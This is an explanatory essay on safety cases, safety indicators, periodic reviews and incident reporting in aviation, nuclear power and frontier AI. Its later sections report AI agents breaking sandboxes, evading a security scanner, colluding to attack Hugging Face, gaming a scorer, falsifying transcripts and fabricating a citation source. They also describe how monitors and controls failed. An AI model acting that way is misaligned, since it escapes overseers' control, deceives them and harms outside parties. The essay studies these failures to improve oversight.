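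| Pilots correct an unintended trim movement within four seconds. | Ordinary airline crews in a simulator, with every alert the fault would cause | More than one crew in 20 takes longer | Redesign the function so that it needs no quick response. |
| Engineers read an AI agent's requests before approving them. | Typical time spent on each request | Under 20 seconds | Limit the number of requests per engineer. |

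Suppose that 88 of the 100 gas detector checks succeed. If the claim were true, the company should expect 95 successes, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 2.18

The result is seven below expectation, and 7 / 2.18 is about 3.2 standard deviations. If the detectors worked 95% of the time, a result this bad would occur in only about one batch in 230. The company must therefore reopen the claim. The platform may still be safe enough, for instance if the rest of the argument needs the detectors to work only 80% of the time, but someone has to show that.

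A threshold of 89 is a compromise between false alarms and missed deterioration. Detectors that meet the 95% claim would cross it by chance in about 1% of batches, or roughly once in eight years if each of a dozen modules has one batch a year. Detectors that had deteriorated to 90% would cross it only about 42% of the time, so the company would probably miss the problem in any single batch. It can do better by also looking at several batches together. The checks must also resemble real demands. A detector that responds when a technician holds test gas against its sensor may still miss a leak upwind of it.

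Injury counts are a poor substitute for such indicators, which measure whether a particular protection works and so can give a warning when nobody has been hurt. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, managers were visiting partly to celebrate its seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Most workplace injuries come from falls, trapped hands and similar accidents. A company can prevent nearly all of these, and so keep its injury count low, while its gas detectors are failing.

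### Reviews every five or ten years

Indicators cover only the claims that someone thought to measure, so older industries also re-examine the whole case on a schedule. Nuclear operators in many countries carry out a periodic safety review of each plant, usually every ten years. They check the plant's condition against its safety case, and its design against both current standards and those in force when it was built. They also consider ageing, new knowledge about earthquakes and floods, and experience at other plants.

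These reviews have found serious problems. In 2021, during the ten-yearly outage of Civaux 1 in France, inspectors looking for damage from temperature changes found cracks in pipes that would carry emergency cooling water to the reactor. The cause turned out to be stress corrosion. Engineers had thought these pipes largely immune to it, and the mistake went unnoticed for about two decades of operation until this inspection. EDF, the operator, then shut down other reactors to inspect them and found more cracks.

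France's fourth round of reviews, for its oldest operating reactors, led to improvements that included new ways to cool a molten core. The reason was that standards had risen since the 1970s, not that anything had broken.

Finding an outdated assumption doesn't help unless somebody acts on it. A 1998 safety review at Blayais, a nuclear plant on the Gironde estuary, concluded that the sea walls needed raising. The operator, EDF, postponed the work, and in December 1999 a storm drove water over the walls and disabled several safety systems. A review should therefore set deadlines for any actions needed, and limits on operation that apply if the operator misses them.

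Operators of British offshore installations must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. Between reviews, they must revise a case whenever necessary and get the regulator's acceptance for any material change. There is little published evidence of what the five-yearly reviews find. Regulators could better judge whether five years is too long if they knew how many claims each review overturned and how long each claim had been false.

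### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed connecting the safety case to operational data so that engineers could update it continually. Engineers identify the uncertain parts of the argument, monitor data that bear on them, analyse how the data affect confidence in the claims, and change the system or the case in response. They also write rules in advance that set out what to do after a given observation. For the gas detectors, a rule might mark the 95% claim as doubtful after a bad batch and alert the engineers responsible for the claims that depend on it.

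The proposal includes an aviation example but no trial, so it shows how such a case could work but not whether it prevents accidents.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) adapts the idea to AI models. It combines the indicators from UL 4600 with arguments written in a form that software can check for consistency. When a test result or a part of the system changes, the software can identify the claims that may no longer hold, and people then decide how to revise them. The paper demonstrates this on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks, not on a model in use.

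This would save much clerical work. If a new model scores above the level that an inability case allows, software can find every dependent claim in seconds, while an engineer might take days and miss one. But the software can follow only the links that people have recorded. If Boeing's engineers had never linked the limit on MCAS to the assumption about pilots, a dynamic case would have shown no problem when the limit rose. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the original argument still has to be right, particularly for the most severe risks, where a catastrophe could be the first evidence from operation that the argument was wrong.

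### OpenAI's six-monthly decision

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, partly to explain how it meets the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, the company records its assessment of a model's risks and safeguards in a Model Report. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports for its most capable models.

OpenAI's commitment is weaker than reassessing each model twice a year, because it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

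The exemption for planned releases is the hardest to defend. It saves work on a model that is about to be replaced, but customers may keep using the old model, and the new one may never arrive. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when its predecessor had been out for less than a month. If a six-monthly decision on that predecessor had been due just before the cancellation, OpenAI could have skipped updating its report solely because it planned a new release. The exemption should lapse if the company postpones the release.

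The test of unchanged capabilities is also too narrow alone, because a model can become more dangerous without changing, for example if customers connect it to new tools or its monitor stops working. The framework covers some of this separately. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting them. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or connections to OpenAI's systems, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed.

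OpenAI also commits to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. This may be its most useful commitment, and outside reviewers found it missing from Google DeepMind's safety case. But the framework attaches no measurements or thresholds to these conditions, so much depends on what the company considers "material". OpenAI will assess the framework itself at least once a year.

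### When to revise early

Ten years is a reasonable interval for a reactor because concrete and steel change slowly and the operator has to ask before modifying them. Six months is long for an AI model. Suppose a developer updates a model every three weeks, and each update has a 2% chance of breaking an assumption in the safety case. After eight updates, or 24 weeks, the chance that at least one has done so is

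1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15

or 15%. A shorter interval would help, but a monthly review could still come three weeks too late, and staff who repeat a full review every month will soon start copying the previous one. It makes more sense to tie revision to events and keep the six-monthly review for slow changes that no event announces. For the AI agent that manages a company's files, the events might include these:

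| Event | What to check before the agent carries on |
|---|---|
| A new model replaces the old one. | What the agent can now do, and whether the monitor still recognises its mistakes |
| An engineer gives the agent a new permission. | Every claim about what the agent cannot reach or delete |
| Researchers find a better way to prompt the model. | Test results that the case uses to show that the model lacks an ability |
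| The company changes the monitor or the approval software. | Whether an alert still stops the agent |
| An indicator crosses its threshold. | The claim it measures and every claim that depends on it |

A report of an incident, at this company or another, should also reopen the claims it contradicts.

The developer can classify updates as nuclear operators classify modifications, so that correcting a spelling mistake in a menu doesn't require the same scrutiny as introducing a new model. When a serious trigger occurs, the developer should withdraw the agent's affected permission or restore the previous version until someone has checked the claim. Otherwise the product team has an incentive to delay the check. Barrett and colleagues' cyberattack example sets a five-day limit for revising the safety case, which suits the speed at which these systems change much better than six months does.

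More triggers also mean more false alarms. If a company checks 40 independent indicators every month, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about five false alarms a year. Staff who have investigated five harmless alarms may be slow to believe the next one. The company can reserve automatic restrictions for the few indicators whose failure could lead directly to severe harm, and give an engineer a week to look into alarms from the others.

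## Learning from incidents and near misses

Incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) can reveal problems that no safety performance indicator was set up to detect. To learn from one, a company has to trace it back to the claim or hazard log entry that was wrong.

### From a report to a repair

Suppose a nurse means to set an infusion pump to 1.5 units an hour, enters 15, and notices before the patient comes to harm. The company's response should go like this:

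| Step | In this example |
|---|---|
| Report | The nurse reports the mistake, although the patient is fine. |
| Investigate | An engineer watches a night shift and finds that the decimal point is hard to see on the dimmed screen. |
| Find what was wrong in the case | The safety case claims that users will notice a wrong dose on the screen. The evidence is a test in a bright office. |
| Revise | The pump now refuses doses above a limit set for each patient, and the claim relies on that limit instead of on the nurse's eyesight. |
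| Check similar systems | Two other pumps have the same screen, so engineers reopen their safety cases too. |
| Test the repair | Nurses enter doses ten times too high on a dimmed screen, and the pump has to refuse every one. |

The third step is easy to skip, because the company can fix this pump without opening the safety case. But if the old claim stays in the safety case, the team designing the next pump may rely on it again. The engineer should also ask why the original test took place in a bright office, since the same team may have tested the alarm there too.

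### Where the loop breaks

Often nobody reports the event. If the hospital disciplines the nurse, other nurses will correct their mistakes without reporting them, and the company will go on believing that users notice wrong doses. Denmark provides some evidence of how much fear of punishment matters. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, kept the reports confidential and gave those who reported protection from punishment. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The new duty to report may explain part of the rise.

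Managers can also choose a fix that leaves the safety case unchanged. If a nurse misreads a screen at night, for example, retraining the nurse is cheap and looks like a response, but the screen is still hard to read in the dark.

A rising number of reports is hard to interpret. Suppose nurses make 200 dosing errors one year and report 10% of them, then make 160 the next year and report 25%. The company receives 20 reports in the first year and 40 in the second, even though errors fell by a fifth. The easiest way for a manager to get a low count is to discourage reports.

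Even a thorough response to an incident may help only the organisation that made it. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had thought their approach clearance allowed them to descend at once. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

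### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The crash led the FAA to set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

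Reporters give their names so that NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, can call them with questions. The analysts then return the part of the form that identifies the reporter and remove identifying details from the report before adding it to a public database. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This confidentiality doesn't cover accidents and crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the name attached.

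The FAA also offers limited immunity. It can still record that a pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

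When a report describes a hazard that needs prompt attention, such as a misleading chart or a badly marked taxiway, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, which might be the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. It can't order anyone to act. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter with extracts from reports, so a pilot at one airline can learn from a mistake at another.

The immunity encourages pilots to report but also skews which mistakes they report. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude knows that radar probably recorded it, and so has a strong incentive to report. The incentive is much weaker for a mistake that nobody else could have noticed. NASA therefore warns against using the database to estimate how common a problem is. If it holds 300 reports of a particular mistake from one year, the mistake probably happened at least 300 times that year, but the true number could be 400 or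 40,000.

It is also hard to measure how many accidents ASRS has prevented. American airliners crash far less often than they did in 1976, but since then they have also gained ground-proximity warnings and collision-avoidance systems, and crews have received better training. The best evidence that ASRS prevents accidents is the individual hazards people fixed after one of its alerts.

Warnings also have little effect if nobody with authority acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters there to ASRS. In records from October 2021 to December 2024, the NTSB found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and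 less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had enough data to see the danger before the collision, but it had left the helicopter route in place.

### How nuclear plants share operating experience

The American nuclear industry set up its own exchange after missing a similar warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The operators misread the symptoms, thought the reactor had too much cooling water and cut back the emergency supply. The plant was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, then urged the company to warn other plants about this mistake. The company had still not warned them in March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with their reactor near full power and about half the core melted.

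Within nine months the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Plants send it reports of equipment failures and operating mistakes, including minor ones. INPO's staff look for events that could happen elsewhere and send reports of the important ones to every plant, with recommended actions. Each plant then works out whether it has the same equipment or procedure, and what to change. Teams that include engineers from other plants later visit to check whether the plant has done this. Operators founded a worldwide counterpart, WANO, in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster.

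This system has stronger follow-up than ASRS, because a plant that ignores a recommendation has to explain itself to its peers. A poor INPO rating can also raise the plant's insurance premiums. INPO keeps its assessments confidential, which encourages candour but makes it hard for outsiders to judge its work. The law separately requires American plants to report significant events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which publishes most of the reports.

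The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. Shared experience probably contributed to the decline, since many shutdowns had causes that plants had in common. But operators also improved training and maintenance in those years, and they had a financial reason to reduce shutdowns.

Davis-Besse later showed that an operator can receive warnings for years without acting on them. In 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick. French engineers had found cracks in similar lids in 1991, and the NRC had warned American operators about boric acid corrosion in 1988. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the operator and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience.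 The operator had the information but still assumed that the deposits on its own lid were harmless.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI went through most of the loop with its model for long tasks, which had failed during internal use in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one case, staff asked the model to work on a public contest, hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub, to improve the training of a small language model. They told it to post the results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions said to post on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them from posting there. This model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox and posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it,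 and six later record-setting entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt, but the model found a way around the scanner and told the user what it was doing.

OpenAI's safeguards checked actions one at a time, on the assumption that a series of acceptable actions would have an acceptable result. The model's behaviour contradicted this, so the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it.

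OpenAI tested the repair by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempts to bypass the safeguards.

Replaying cases to test safeguards is good practice, but OpenAI did not publish how many cases it replayed or what share the safeguards caught. Even a perfect score on a small set would be modest evidence. If the safeguards caught 20 out of 20 independent cases, the company could be 95% confident only that they would miss fewer than about 14% of similar ones.

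A replay also can't show whether the safeguards would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI points out that the model may not repeat its old behaviour, because its actions vary and the company could not recreate each situation exactly.

The severity ratings also deserve scrutiny. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine, but it timed out before it ran. An aviation analyst would treat that as a near miss, because a timeout is not a safeguard, and would rate it by the damage it could have done. That damage might have been small, since the command would have affected only one machine.

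The next step would have been to check similar systems. OpenAI had been monitoring the reasoning of models that employees used for coding, but had paid less attention to models in research tests. Some of those models were just as persistent. On 20 July, the day it published its post, OpenAI found evidence that agents in one of these tests had attacked Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

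OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop them, so it depended on the test environment to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) show that at least four assumptions behind this arrangement were false:

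| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet. | They reached it and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. |
| Agents on separate tasks cannot work together. | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. |
| The agents can solve their tasks as intended. | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. |
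| Staff will recognise a serious warning and stop the test. | Staff saw warnings in May, June and early July, but the tests continued or soon resumed. |

The last row matters most for learning from incidents. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the same test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July an internal service broke down, and staff then found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the openings they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

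The engineers had repaired the service but still assumed it would contain these agents. They might have questioned that assumption if they had connected the July breakdown with the earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' messages were. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

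OpenAI also found a cause in its training, where some agents had earned rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Better containment would therefore fix only part of the problem.

The two reports differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI writes that they were looking online for solutions to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The right fix depends on which account is correct, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

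METR and OpenAI differ on how far investigators can trust the records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two may be describing different records, but a company that uses transcripts to correct a safety case needs to establish how far it can trust them.

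METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI. The company originally planned two, then invited them back after they raised questions and noted gaps in the data. Their agreement excluded OpenAI's response and planned repairs, so they could not independently assess why staff had let the tests continue. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but METR says it disclosed in the report any other removals that were important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but admits that it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting decisions.

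METR has since called for deeper investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects these investigations to take weeks or months.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the main model and its derivatives in July. It removed the compromised service from the research environment, restricted network access and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. It says this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July.

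The company also checked whether its products were exposed to the same hazard. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary use reduced their tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. This is reassuring about the products, but research tests that run without those instructions and software don't get the same protection.

In its technical report, OpenAI promises severity levels that determine when staff must escalate a warning, and clearer authority to stop a test. OpenAI was right to address these weaknesses, but the changes were unfinished or had not worked by 20 September, when staff were again unsure whether to stop a run.

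### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Outsiders have sometimes learned of an AI incident before its developer reported it. In September 2026 researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on an old German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late.

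On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting model misalignment, along with its first six reports. Any employee can flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that each report should cover what happened, any harm, how the company found out and what it will do next. OpenAI may publish before it has fixed the problem so that other developers can look for the same behaviour sooner.

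OpenAI's target deadlines are six business days for simple cases and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline, and the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The lack of a deadline is understandable for a full account, but a short early warning would help other companies while the investigation continues.

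In one case from the first six reports, a model answered a question about lakes correctly, then uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express dates what appears to be the same episode to October 2025. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery date as 25 May 2026, and OpenAI published the case in September. If the episodes are the same, it took about seven months to find the case and nearly four more to publish it, and the new deadlines shorten only the second delay.

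OpenAI says the six reports do not show how often its models misbehave. NASA gives the same warning about ASRS, but its reports come from thousands of people at many companies, and a manager at one airline can't decide which reports NASA reads.

### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and NIST, which develops technical standards. The practices use the term "super intelligence", which an executive order now requires in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov.

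They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. An agent that follows a hidden malicious instruction doesn't count, because someone instructed it. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. By these definitions, the warnings at OpenAI in May and June were at least near misses.

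Several of the practices match steps in the loop. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) lists preserving the evidence, checking similar agents, and replaying the incident to verify that the new controls would have caught it. Operators should then document the risk they accept by restarting. If the incident happened during training, they should also choose a repair that doesn't teach the model to hide the behaviour.

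According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies ask companies to report incidents and near misses to centres at NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible. A company that ignores the recommended practices faces no direct penalty.

### Legal duties to report

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier AI to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most near misses fall outside the law because its definition of an incident mostly covers events that have already caused injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of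 catastrophe.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Its code of practice sets a deadline of two to 15 days for the initial report, depending on the harm, and allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's governance framework includes procedures for investigating critical safety incidents and reporting them to outside authorities.

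American federal law is less settled. A 2022 act will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the White House was still reviewing the final rule on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule's final scope is unknown, so it may not cover AI developers. A Senate bill would also require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

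### How AI reporting compares with aviation

| | ASRS | OpenAI's framework | The October practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | OpenAI's own safety and alignment staff | Centres at NIST and the NSA |
| Protection for reporters | NASA removes names, and the FAA waives penalties for many honest mistakes. | Company policy treats retaliation as misconduct. | Voluntary guidance cannot grant immunity. |
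| Near misses | They make up most of the reports. | Staff can flag misbehaviour that did no harm. | Companies are asked to report them. |
| How competitors learn | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database | Reports that OpenAI chooses to publish | Whatever companies or the agencies pass on |

NIST is the closest equivalent to NASA, because it sets standards and does not punish companies. But a company that reports a near miss may worry about lawsuits. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack. The National Law Review predicts that the new definitions will shape what opponents in court can demand. It suggests that companies consider having lawyers direct their investigations to keep them confidential. A company that follows this advice may share less of what it learns.

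Removing names from a report hides its source less well in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have sent a report about a missed altitude, but only a handful of companies could have run 1,200 agents in one test. Nuclear power is a better model here. Plant operators know who had an accident and share the details anyway, because they have agreed to keep the details within the industry and because another Three Mile Island would hurt every operator. AI developers have a similar common interest, but they also compete over the technical details that would explain an incident.

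NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a May 2026 workshop, distinguished ongoing information sharing among developers and others from formal reports to government. AI needs both, because a formal report may take weeks and another company may be running a similar test in the meantime. California keeps incident reports out of public records and plans to publish only an anonymised yearly summary, which will be too late and too general to help that company.

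Engineers who report problems need protection from their employers more than from a regulator. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites staff to report worries about AI safety, but the company judges whether it has kept its own promise not to retaliate. SB 53 gives legal protection to employees whose work is managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer on another team who notices agents leaving each other messages might not be protected. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes a compulsory federal database, along with a channel for engineers and whistleblowers that removes identifying details. Colleagues might still guess who had reported an unusual test, so the channel would work better if the law also protected everyone who used it in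 good faith.
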